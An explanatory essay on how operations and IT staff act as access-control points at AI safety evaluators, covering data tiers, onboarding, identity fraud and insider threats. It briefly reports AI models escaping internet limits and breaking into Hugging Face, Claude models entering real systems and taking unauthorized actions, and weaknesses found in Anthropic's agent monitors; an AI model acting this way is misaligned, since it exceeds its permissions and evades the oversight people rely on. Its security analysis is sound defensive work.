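# Operations and IT staff as security control points in AI safety organizations

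## What AI safety organizations protect and who manages access to it

AI safety organizations study whether advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how developers might prevent it. Much of that work depends on non-public material, such as unreleased models, unpublished test results and technical facts that a criminal could use. Operations staff and IT administrators do much of the work of opening accounts, handing out laptops and deciding who can read which files. Operations staff run hiring, contracts, finance, offices and internal administration, while IT administrators can create accounts, change permissions or configure devices for others. A control point is any step at which a person or system can grant, refuse, limit or withdraw access to something sensitive.

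### The organizations, and why developers lend them access

An evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Examples include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit based in California, and Apollo Research. Research nonprofits such as Transluce and Redwood Research build methods for studying models and sometimes evaluate them too, so the two groups overlap. Governments have also set up their own institutes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI lab. Developers also employ safety teams, whose members already have much of the access that outsiders must request.

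Developers give outsiders access for several reasons. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some would help malicious actors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it uses outside testing to validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots. Regulation is another reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside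 auditor every year.

Until recently, developers gave outside evaluators only a way to send questions to a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one stage of training), often shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees.

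AI companies have since given outside assessors varying degrees of access. Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat. Even with these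 limits, assessors have far more access than a question-and-answer test gave them.

### Three things to protect

**Sensitive model access** means access to unreleased models, hidden reasoning, or models with reduced safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement.

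A thief with the same access could ask the model without guardrails for help that the public version refuses. Accidents in tests run by people who meant no harm give some idea of the damage a thief could do deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, got into real computer systems because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5, also without those safeguards, took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

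**Unpublished results** are findings, transcripts and facts about models or developers that are not public. Some are valuable to competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material "could accelerate other AI developers." Many safety researchers already think AI development is moving dangerously fast, so a leak of such material would undermine the evaluator's purpose as well as harm its partner's business.

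A leak would also be awkward because evaluators work with competing AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, a small nonprofit, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of these companies could reasonably refuse to take part again if its secrets reached the others. Some of the material evaluators hold may stay confidential indefinitely. For example, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

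**Hazardous information** is true information whose spread could help someone cause serious harm. It need not come from a secret model. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR staff member who spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Until Anthropic fixed them, a list of those weaknesses would have helped anyone who wanted an agent to avoid detection. Correct answers from a test of biological knowledge could be more harmful. The public bears most of the harm from the spread of such information, but it has no contract with the evaluator and no say in how carefully the evaluator stores its files.

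The categories overlap. For example, if an unreleased model without safeguards writes a working attack on a widely used program, the transcript is both an unpublished result and hazardous information, and only people with sensitive model access could have produced it.

An organization's options after a theft depend on what was stolen. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a program to a service and gives it access, and whoever issued the key can cancel it. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key to public models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. Once METR's staff traced the theft, they replaced every credential on the compromised machine, which prevented further use of the key but did not recover the credits.

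Quick detection limits the damage from a stolen key because staff can cancel it, but they can't take back confidential information once an outsider has read it. The controls protecting that information therefore have to work before a breach. In May 2026, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible to outsiders, including some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the bug, METR took the service offline, and its investigation found no sign that attackers had read the data. If they had, fixing the bug would not have undone the disclosure.

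### How METR sorts its data

In its account of those two incidents, METR (2026) set out four categories of company data, from least to most sensitive.

| Category | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Data that METR shows to everyone | A transcript on its website |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models, and keys to those models | A new version of its "time horizon" estimates (a measure of how long a task a model can complete) that uses only older models |
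| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models or with hidden reasoning, and the keys that give such access | A key to a model without its production safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Developers' intellectual property and business information | The release date of a model, or an incident inside a developer |

METR keeps the two upper categories behind information barriers, which are rules, backed by technical limits, that restrict material to a named group within an organization. Researchers who work with the two lower categories face fewer obstacles. This is deliberate, because a rule that slowed every task would greatly hinder research and protect mostly public material.

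Borderline cases take some judgment. A public model stays in the generic category even when the developer has agreed to keep no record of METR's requests. It moves to a higher category if the developer has disabled its safeguards or a government has restricted access to it. METR calls the scheme simplified and also marks documents and chat channels with six finer confidentiality levels.

The top category consists of things people know, such as how a developer trains its models, and contains no keys. METR does not explain this ranking, but it fits the difference between a key and a fact. The scheme has no separate category for hazardous information. It sorts material mainly by confidentiality, so a dangerous finding about a public model could end up in the second category unless somebody noticed the danger and moved it.

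### Who does the administrative work

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report*, an outside audit of how METR had designed its security controls as of August 2025, describes how the organization divided work among its staff of about 30. The operations lead oversaw finance, human resources, legal work and governance, and dealt with outside lawyers and accountants. Operations staff handled logistics and administrative support. An engineering lead and engineering staff built and maintained the platform on which METR tests models, and the IT and engineering team monitored the systems and managed backups. The rest worked in leadership, research and policy.

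Operations staff, whose job descriptions included logistics and human resources, shared provisioning (giving people accounts and permissions) with the system administrator. The list of roles included no dedicated security post. METR hired a security lead in 2026 as part of the changes it made after the two incidents.

Much of the infrastructure belonged to vendors, the outside companies that supply software, staff, hosting or testing. The audit names a dozen services that METR used to build, run and secure its platform, including Google Workspace for email and documents, Slack for internal chat, GitHub for source code, Bitwarden for passwords, Amazon Web Services (AWS) for computing, and Hugging Face for models and datasets. A 30-person nonprofit could hardly build all of this itself, and the large vendors probably secure their own services better than it would. But somebody at METR must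 still configure each service correctly and keep its list of users current.

### From signed contract to first query

Suppose METR hires a researcher to help test an unreleased model. The steps below come from the 2025 audit and METR's February 2026 description of its security measures, so some vendors may have changed since.

Before a researcher's first day, METR checks their references and runs a background check through a company called Checkr. On joining, the researcher signs a confidentiality agreement and acknowledges the code of conduct. A colleague then gives them one-to-one confidentiality training, which includes mock questioning like that of a curious friend or journalist. The researcher must also read METR's policies and complete security training within 30 days of hire, so they could start work before finishing the training.

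Operations and the system administrator then assign permissions to the researcher's accounts by role, following least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access required for its task. Logins go through an identity provider, the central service that checks who a user is before other services let them in. The audit lists Auth0 for this purpose. METR accepts only logins that use FIDO2, a standard behind hardware security keys. These small devices prove their owner's identity by cryptography and give a fake login page nothing that an attacker could reuse. Once logged in, the researcher can reach email, chat and the password manager.

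Most METR services accept logins only from devices METR has approved, so a researcher needs an approved laptop as well as an account. An administrator enrolls the laptop in device management, software that lets an organization control its computers' settings and updates from one place. METR used Kandji for this. The laptop runs only programs on an approved list, and the researcher must open METR's systems in a separate browser profile that permits only approved extensions.

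At this stage, the researcher can read much of METR's internal material but cannot use the unreleased model until someone adds them to the evaluation. This step gives access to more sensitive material than any earlier approval, but METR's description does not identify who approves it. Members of the evaluation team get access to a private copy of the testing code. They also learn the model's codename, an animal name such as "playful-panda," and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Colleagues outside the team cannot query the model or read its outputs.

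To send the first question, the researcher connects through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection to a private network from elsewhere. METR's VPN came from Tailscale and requires proof of identity again. The question then goes to METR's platform, which runs largely on AWS, and passes through an internal relay called Middleman. The relay checks permission on every request, so a researcher who leaves the evaluation can lose access to the model without losing a laptop or an email account. The final requirement for access is the developer's API key, which the developer can withdraw at any time.

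METR collects records from most of these services in one place, a practice known as central logging, so that staff can search them together and software can flag odd behavior. The logging tool in the audit was Datadog. The system escalates any alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours.

When evaluators work inside a developer's office, the developer takes over many of these steps. OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who takes part in the pilot, may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest, and provides the devices they use on site. Anthropic likewise supplied six METR employees with company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The evaluator's operations staff then control less of the equipment, but they still choose whom to hire and send.

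## The case for treating operations and IT staff as security control points

A step in someone's work is a control point if doing it differently would change who can reach something sensitive. When an IT administrator adds a researcher to a restricted chat channel, that step is a control point because the researcher would otherwise have no access to the channel. For a recruiter, writing a job advertisement is not a control point, but deciding whether a bad reference should end an application is, because the person hired will soon have an account.

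### Policies, designs and weak links

A written policy is not a control point. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about sensitive information in the names of calendar events, which appear on displays for booking meeting rooms, but the warning works only if each employee remembers it. An administrator who set the displays to hide event names would solve the problem even when employees forget. METR does use technical limits of this kind elsewhere, such as preventing staff from sharing a document outside the organization unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

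A security engineer's design determines which control points exist and what happens at each one by default. METR's internal relay, for example, can only apply the permissions people have set. If nobody has revoked the access of a researcher who left the project last month, the relay will still accept that researcher's requests.

Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), wrote that human operators are generally the weakest part of a computing system, and gave the example of help desk employees whom attackers exploit to reset passwords. A reset password may not be enough to get in, because access controls often work in layers and an attacker must get past all of them. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers: the password, the check for an approved laptop and the permission to use a model. If the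 layers fail independently, the attacker gets past all three one time in a thousand. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account that can reset the password, approve the laptop and grant the permission can get past all three at once. Administrative work therefore deserves special attention even if the people who do it are no more careless than researchers.

### The argument and its premises

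The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reach sensitive material through accounts, devices, storage and contracts.
2. Operations and IT staff create, change and remove most of these.
3. Errors in that work have opened access in practice.
4. Therefore, the quality of the work limits how well an organization can protect the material.

Controls on accounts, devices, storage and contracts cover nearly every way of reaching a file or a model, but not what people remember. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model's results can describe them over dinner, and no account setting prevents that. METR wrote its confidentiality policy largely with conversation in mind. It even counts confirming that it lacks access to something as a slip, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. Operations and IT staff can only reduce the risk beforehand, by training people and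 limiting how many of them learn the secret.

Operations and IT staff control most formal access permissions. METR reports that routine provisioning and deprovisioning account for the vast majority of its access changes, with periodic reviews as a backstop. But researchers also create their own routes to data, as do engineers whenever they set up a database or a public website. One METR researcher put an API key on a personal server, and attackers stole it. Administrators decide who may open a file, but anyone who can open it can usually copy it somewhere the administrators don't know about. Earlier decisions about permissions still limit the loss, and in this case the attackers gained no access to sensitive models because the researcher had none.

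There is good evidence that errors in handling access have let outsiders in, but less evidence that operations staff made those errors. Ladish and Heim describe how hackers manipulated a small number of Twitter employees in 2020, obtained their credentials and used the company's internal tools to take over the accounts of prominent people, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates. In May 2026, a bug in METR's transcript viewer exposed sensitive results only because someone had also mistakenly put them in a database meant for data from non-sensitive models. METR did not identify who misplaced them, and engineers rather than operations staff run its platform. Neither incident began with office staff failing to close an account, but both support taking routine handling of access seriously, whoever does it.

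The strongest objection to the conclusion is that good design can make a clerical error harmless. After the May incident, METR moved its public applications into a separate environment so that a misconfigured public service cannot expose internal data. It also encrypts certain sensitive files so that only authorized devices can read them, which would make a file sent to the wrong address useless to the recipient.

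Such designs are better than relying on everyone to be careful, but they still depend on a few human decisions, such as which data belongs in the public environment and which laptops count as authorized. If an employee copied a sensitive transcript into the public environment, the separation between the two systems would not protect it. The quality of routine work therefore limits protection only where the design leaves a decision to a person. Small organizations probably leave more of these decisions to people, since they have fewer engineers to automate them.

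### The objection from state attackers

Some security professionals think that no private organization could feasibly spend enough to keep out a major state determined to get in. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that advanced state attackers can compromise almost any target. They can use zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. One of Ladish's examples is a tool that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. It took over an iPhone by sending it a message, and the owner did not have to click on anything, so careful account management would not have stopped it.

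A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post went further, writing that preventing attacks by states is probably impossible without another state's help, and that even the US National Security Agency and the CIA have not managed to detect all their moles. On this view, an evaluator with a few dozen employees gains little from access reviews, because the attackers who matter most will get in anyway.

Ladish's own account partly answers this. Zero-days cost millions of dollars to develop, and using one risks revealing it to defenders, who can then fix the flaw. States must therefore choose their targets, and each extra obstacle makes a target less attractive. RAND, a research organization, grades security levels by the kind of attacker they can withstand. But the cost argument is weaker now than in 2024. In *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (2026), RobertM pointed to the many zero-days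 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found and warned that a wave of large-scale attacks might follow. If AI makes zero-days cheap to find, attackers can afford to use them on less valuable targets.

Most attackers are not major states. The people who probed METR's systems in May 2026 appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to automate much of the work, which included credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from other sites), scanning newly deployed services for flaws and sending staff deceptive messages. Routine controls can block much of this. A stolen password is of little use if the login also requires a hardware key, and an administrator who keeps track of public services can shut down the forgotten ones.

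Simple methods have also worked against far richer targets. In 2022, Lapsus$, a group Ladish described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group first got in entirely by tricking people (social engineering), without any zero-days. It also broke into Microsoft and Okta, which provides identity services to other companies. Nvidia could presumably afford excellent engineers, so money alone doesn't prevent such attacks.

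Small organizations can get much of this protection without building it themselves. The commenter who doubted that anyone could stop a state recommended using Google's office and cloud services with strict account protection and simple, locked-down laptops. The commenter roughly estimated that this would provide 80–90% of the practical protection Google's own employees have.

Routine controls also affect how easily a state could reach a better-defended partner. Ladish recounts that Chinese attackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others. An evaluator could offer a similar route to an AI developer's secrets. It may not be able to keep a major state out, but it can avoid being the easiest way in. It is safest to hold as little as possible of the material such a state would spend heavily to get, and to delete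 it as soon as possible. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) lists short data retention among the methods METR has used to protect outside collaborators' information.

### Administrators as targets and insiders

Relying on administrators also creates risk. They usually have the widest access in an organization, so an attacker gains more by taking over an administrator's account than a researcher's. As insiders, administrators could also misuse their access, be pressured or make a damaging mistake. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence on June 18, 2013 that a system administrator helps run a system and sets its conditions and auditing, according to the committee's transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*. An administrator who controls the auditing may be able to hide their own actions.

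In 2013, Edward Snowden gave journalists classified documents on the NSA's surveillance programs. He was a contractor and system administrator for the agency in Hawaii, where he ran its SharePoint account, a system for storing and sharing documents. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said in response to questions about Snowden that his job was to move data and that he had access to thumb drives, according to DVIDS's *Alexander*, a report from a US military news service. The Department of Defense Inspector General estimated that Snowden removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

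How he got them is less certain. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) concluded that Snowden used his administrator's access to search co-workers' personal drives and misled colleagues to obtain their credentials. But the committee did not interview Snowden, and its staff did not speak directly to his NSA colleagues, relying instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The Intercept's *Newly declassified House Intel report on Snowden is rifled with obvious falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden dismissed the review as full of obvious falsehoods and that the journalist Barton Gellman, whose reporting he cited, also criticized it. Snowden was certainly an administrator, though, and that role alone gave him unusual opportunities.

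Vetting had not stopped Snowden, who by the committee's account had passed a polygraph test and an investigation for a top secret clearance that turned up only one negative item. The Washington Times (2013) reported Alexander's testimony that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had comparable access in parts of the network. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) summarized his diagnosis as too many people having access.

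### The NSA's two-person rule

The NSA responded with a two-person rule. An administrator could access or move key information only with a second administrator present. The agency also locked its server rooms and required two people to enter them. The security writer Bruce Schneier relayed these details in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, along with Alexander's warning that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that the agency also looked into automating more of its administrators' work. Automation can reduce the number of people who need wide access, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever can change the automated program.

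These measures belonged to a program of 40 security initiatives that the NSA's director wanted finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34. The Inspector General then examined seven of the 40 that it considered especially important and visited four sites. Government Executive (2017) credited the NSA with implementing four of the seven, but the auditors had judged two of those four only partly done, including the two-person rule for data centers and machine rooms. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms.

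Some of the other failures were clerical. Before the program began, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, meaning more access than normal work requires. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet kept by hand, which officials told the auditors they no longer had. The NSA removed privileged access from some users and made them apply to get it back, but the total then rose steadily, and without a starting count the agency could not show that it had reduced the number. The list of people allowed to move data on removable media, such as thumb drives, had also become corrupted in the months before the breach.

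In its reply, the NSA defended its progress, said it had acted quickly because the threat was urgent and argued that no single measure could eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors agreed with the last point but thought the agency could have done more. Their work shows that a wealthy agency with a strong reason to act struggled for three years with locks, lists and permissions, though it does not establish whether a complete two-person rule would have stopped Snowden. A small nonprofit has the advantage of having far fewer of each control to manage.

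### Dividing an administrator's power

Separation of duties means giving different steps of a task to different people, so that nobody can complete a harmful action alone. At METR, people cannot approve their own changes to the organization's software or infrastructure. Once someone else approves a change, the system installs it automatically and keeps a permanent record. The same principle applies to accounts. One person could approve a researcher's access to an unreleased model, another could grant it and a third could check the logs. If the person granting access can also edit the logs, much of the benefit is lost.

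A more general form of two-person approval requires M of N authorized people to approve a step. The commenter on Ladish and Heim's post suggested that M should be larger than the greatest number of moles an organization expects, and that no individual should have full control of any machine. If three of five administrators must approve a change, two dishonest ones cannot make it by themselves. But the change has to wait if three of the five are ill or asleep. An organization with only two administrators could not make such changes while either was on holiday, so it may need to train a manager as a third approver and reserve the rule for its most dangerous actions.

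A second approver helps only if they judge each request independently. A busy colleague may approve everything out of habit, which a manager can test by occasionally submitting a request that the approver ought to refuse. An insider who has obtained a colleague's credentials, as the House committee accused Snowden of doing, could supply both approvals. Requiring each approver to use their own hardware key makes this much harder.

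Separate admin accounts protect mainly against outsiders. An administrator reads email and browses the web with an ordinary account and switches to another account only to change permissions or settings. An attacker who takes over the ordinary account through a phishing email still cannot create users or approve laptops. METR uses dedicated admin accounts and enrolls them in Google's Advanced Protection Program, which adds stricter safeguards. Separate accounts do little against a dishonest administrator, who can log in to both, so an organization also needs the approvals and independent logs described above, especially for its most trusted staff.

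### When accepting weaker security is reasonable

All these controls take time, and some organizations reasonably decide to do without them. A small team runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. RobertM, one of the forum's administrators, said the team often slightly favors speed over security, as an early-stage startup would, and broadly endorsed this approach. The team had no immediate plans to change after the announcement of Claude Mythos, though it might audit its code if the cost fell far enough.

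LessWrong stores private messages, unpublished drafts, email addresses and voting histories, but no credit card details. RobertM expected an attacker to scan a stolen database for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and API keys, and then lose interest. Users could protect themselves by replacing any key they had ever put in a message or draft, whereas rebuilding the site to reliably delete users' data would take many months of engineering. RobertM also told users not to keep highly sensitive information on the site.

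One commenter found this too complacent, arguing that leaks are irreversible and that some people who wrote on LessWrong years ago now hold important positions, which makes their old messages more useful to blackmailers and political opponents. The commenter proposed deleting private messages after a year of inactivity and emailing users a copy first. Someone replying on behalf of the site put the chance that attackers would publish everyone's messages below 5% and thought users would hate to lose their archives. The commenter is more convincing about old messages, because a message its author once judged safe to send can become more dangerous as the author's career advances. Still, a forum that has given users fair warning and never promised secure storage can defend accepting some risk.

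An evaluator can't use the same defense, because it has promised developers confidentiality and may hold information that could hurt the public. Similarly, RobertM wrote the post's broader security advice mostly for people without highly sensitive corporate secrets, and acknowledged in a footnote that this left out employees of AI labs and of evaluators that receive such information from them.

The right balance therefore depends on what an organization holds, which can change quickly. A research nonprofit that works only with public models and publishes nearly everything could reasonably follow LessWrong's example, provided its findings are not dangerous in themselves. It should reconsider before signing its first agreement for access to an unreleased model. By then, its staff will have accounts, laptops and shared folders set up when speed mattered more than secrecy, and someone will have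 to check them all before the new material arrives.

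## Onboarding: identity checks, background checks and confidentiality training

Onboarding gives a new hire accounts, equipment and access to colleagues' conversations. Before granting this access, an organization needs to know whether the person is who they claim to be, whether there is a known reason not to trust them, and whether they understand what must stay secret. A good result on one of these questions is no evidence about the others. For example, an impostor can complete confidentiality training, and an honest researcher with a clean record can reveal a model's release date at a party.

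| Check | Question it helps to answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document, compared with a live face | Is this the person they claim to be? | A real document that its owner has lent out, or a stand-in who attends the interview |
| Criminal-record check | Is there a known reason not to trust them? | Offenses that no court recorded, debts, outside pressure and anything that happens later |
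| Calls to past employers and universities | Both of the above | Misconduct that colleagues never noticed |
| Confidentiality agreement | Do they know what must stay secret? | A person who means to break it |
| Confidentiality training | Do they know what must stay secret? | Deliberate leaks |

METR puts new employees through most of these.

The identity check should come first, because a background check looks up the history of a name. If the applicant is using someone else's name, the check can return accurate records about the wrong person. Kapko (2026) reports in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* that in 2025 a defense contractor let conspirators use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs. The scheme had limited success, but an employer who looked up the applicant's records would have found a real person whom the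 government had already vetted.

### The North Korean remote-worker scheme

Much of the evidence on identity fraud in hiring concerns North Korea, whose programmers take remote jobs abroad under false names to fund its weapons programs. According to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), these workers, who often live in North Korea, China or Russia, forge identity documents or use those of real people. Some of these identities come from brokers. One broker in Kyiv sold stolen American identities that helped workers get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

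The worker, or a stand-in, then passes the interviews. The employer ships a laptop to an address in the expected country, where a paid helper, or facilitator, keeps it running beside many others in a "laptop farm." The facilitator installs remote-access software or attaches a KVM switch, a device that can relay the keyboard, screen and mouse over the internet. The worker can then use the laptop from another continent while the employer sees it connecting from a house in New Jersey.

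Hardware keys and approved laptops stop a thief who has only a password, but they offer little protection against an impostor the organization has hired, because the organization itself sends both to the impostor's facilitator.

In April 2026, two New Jersey men received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months for running a fraudulent remote IT worker scheme. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to obtain jobs at more than 100 US companies from about 2021 to October 2024. It earned North Korea over $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damages. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate of $800 million a year for all such schemes.

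Attempts are much more common than prosecutions. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. Okta sells identity services, so it benefits from alarm about the problem, and its figures count interviews rather than hires. Still, a nonprofit that advertises a remote engineering job should expect some of these applicants. *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Amazon's count of attempts had roughly doubled in a year, and that applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

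None of these accounts names an AI safety organization as a victim. The closest case is a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, one of the employers in the New Jersey prosecution. Between January and April 2024, a conspirator abroad used the company's laptop to access technical files, some marked as subject to US arms-export controls.

Most North Korean IT workers probably want a salary more than secrets, but they also steal data. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) describes workers who copied their employers' code to personal accounts and demanded a ransom for it once they were discovered. Some published the code. An evaluator that found such a worker on its staff would have to assume that the worker had kept a copy of everything they could open.

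### How to check an identity

The FBI (2025) advises employers to compare an applicant's photographs and contact details across documents, social media and payment accounts, and to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the employers and universities. Staff should look up the phone numbers for these checks independently, since a number on a résumé may belong to an accomplice. Facilitators have also helped workers buy background-check services, presumably to see in advance what an employer will find.

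The FBI suggests asking applicants on video calls to point the camera out of a window and answer questions about the area. Waving a hand in front of the face may disrupt an AI-generated image, though this probably works less well each year as the software improves. Clumsy English is also a weaker clue than it was. In a 2026 alert issued with ten other countries, the FBI noted that language models can now write convincing profiles.

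Operations staff are well placed to notice other signs of fraud because they arrange deliveries and payroll. The law firm Skadden's guide *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) lists mismatches between a worker's claimed home, identity documents and shipping address, as well as reluctance to join unplanned video calls. The FBI advises sending a laptop only to the address on the identity document unless the employee can prove another one. Many honest people have moved since they got their driver's license, so a mismatch justifies asking for a lease or a utility bill but not withdrawing the offer.

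Meeting in person is the strongest of these checks, but it is not conclusive. According to the 2026 alert, workers increasingly use stand-ins, who may even meet an employer face to face. The FBI therefore recommends keeping images from interviews to compare with whoever attends later meetings, and repeating identity checks throughout a remote worker's employment. A small evaluator could fly each remote hire in for the first week, compare their passport with their face and the interview recording, and hand over the laptop and hardware key in person. The trip would cost little compared with a researcher's salary. Regular video calls with colleagues who have met the hire would then make a later substitution much harder.

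### Outside pressure

A genuine applicant may still be working for someone else, or come under pressure to do so. A criminal-record check covers offenses that a court recorded, so it cannot reveal a debt, a threat to a relative, or an offer of money made two years after hiring.

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of planting a recording device in a conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the engineer was a Saudi national who joined the company in 2025. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) described an applicant who looked ideal on paper, with a place at MIT, a job at Meta, a green card and more than a decade in the United States.

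Prosecutors later alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reported that investigators were considering economic espionage charges. These allegations are unproven, and even if they are true, a routine hiring check probably would not have caught the problem.

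A declaration of outside interests partly fills this gap. The employer asks all staff about other jobs, investments and advice they give to governments, and asks again every year. About a month before his arrest, the OpenAI engineer said in a podcast interview that he and other Saudi professionals in Silicon Valley advised Saudi organizations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Such work is common and usually innocent, and a spy would leave anything incriminating off the form. The declaration mainly helps honest employees, who then know whom to tell if an acquaintance starts offering money for information.

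Large developers can also hire experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly recruited from US intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A nonprofit with 30 employees can hardly run its own counterintelligence team, so it depends more on limiting what each person can access.

### Teaching people what to keep secret

Confidentiality training is meant to prevent accidental disclosures. METR's mock questioning is useful because reading a policy does little to prepare employees for a friend who asks which model they are testing. If employees refuse to answer only when they have something to hide, the refusal reveals that they have a secret. METR's policy therefore provides standard responses to sensitive questions, and practice helps employees give the same reply whether or not they are hiding something.

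The policy also requires staff to base their comments about AI developers on public information and to avoid sweeping judgments. An employee may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But outside official communication, employees should not say that no lab has a model close to doing a given task. Listeners know that METR sees unreleased models, so they could mistake an offhand opinion for inside information. METR's list of easy mistakes includes discussing sensitive work in rooms with poor soundproofing and betting on public prediction markets about subjects where an employee may have inside knowledge.

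Training continues after the first week. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, reviews what went wrong, and publicly credits people who handle confidential information carefully. Staff can report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel. This makes sense because an employee who expects punishment will hide a slip, and colleagues lose the chance to limit the damage. However, METR's account gives no figures on whether the training reduces leaks, and the training would not stop someone who wanted to leak.

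### What a new hire can reach before training

The FBI advises employers not to give new hires access to any system until their background checks are complete. METR's 30-day deadline for security training is looser. An auditor can easily check whether staff met the deadline, and many people probably finish well before it. But a month is a long time for someone to have a working email account without training in how attackers might use it.

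An organization can tie each level of access to a completed onboarding step. On the first day, a new hire needs email, a calendar, general chat channels and published material. Access to unpublished results from public models can wait until the hire has finished both kinds of training, which should take hours rather than weeks. Access to an unreleased model should require every check and a request from the project lead.

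The rule works only if whoever grants access can see the training record. Otherwise an impatient colleague will add a new hire to a restricted channel before they finish training, and nobody will notice.

### Fellows, agency contractors and former lab employees

A 30-day training deadline could leave a research fellow untrained for more than 40% of a ten-week fellowship. The fellow's legal status also matters. METR's 2025 audit lists background checks for employees but only confidentiality agreements for contractors, and a fellow on a stipend might not clearly belong to either group.

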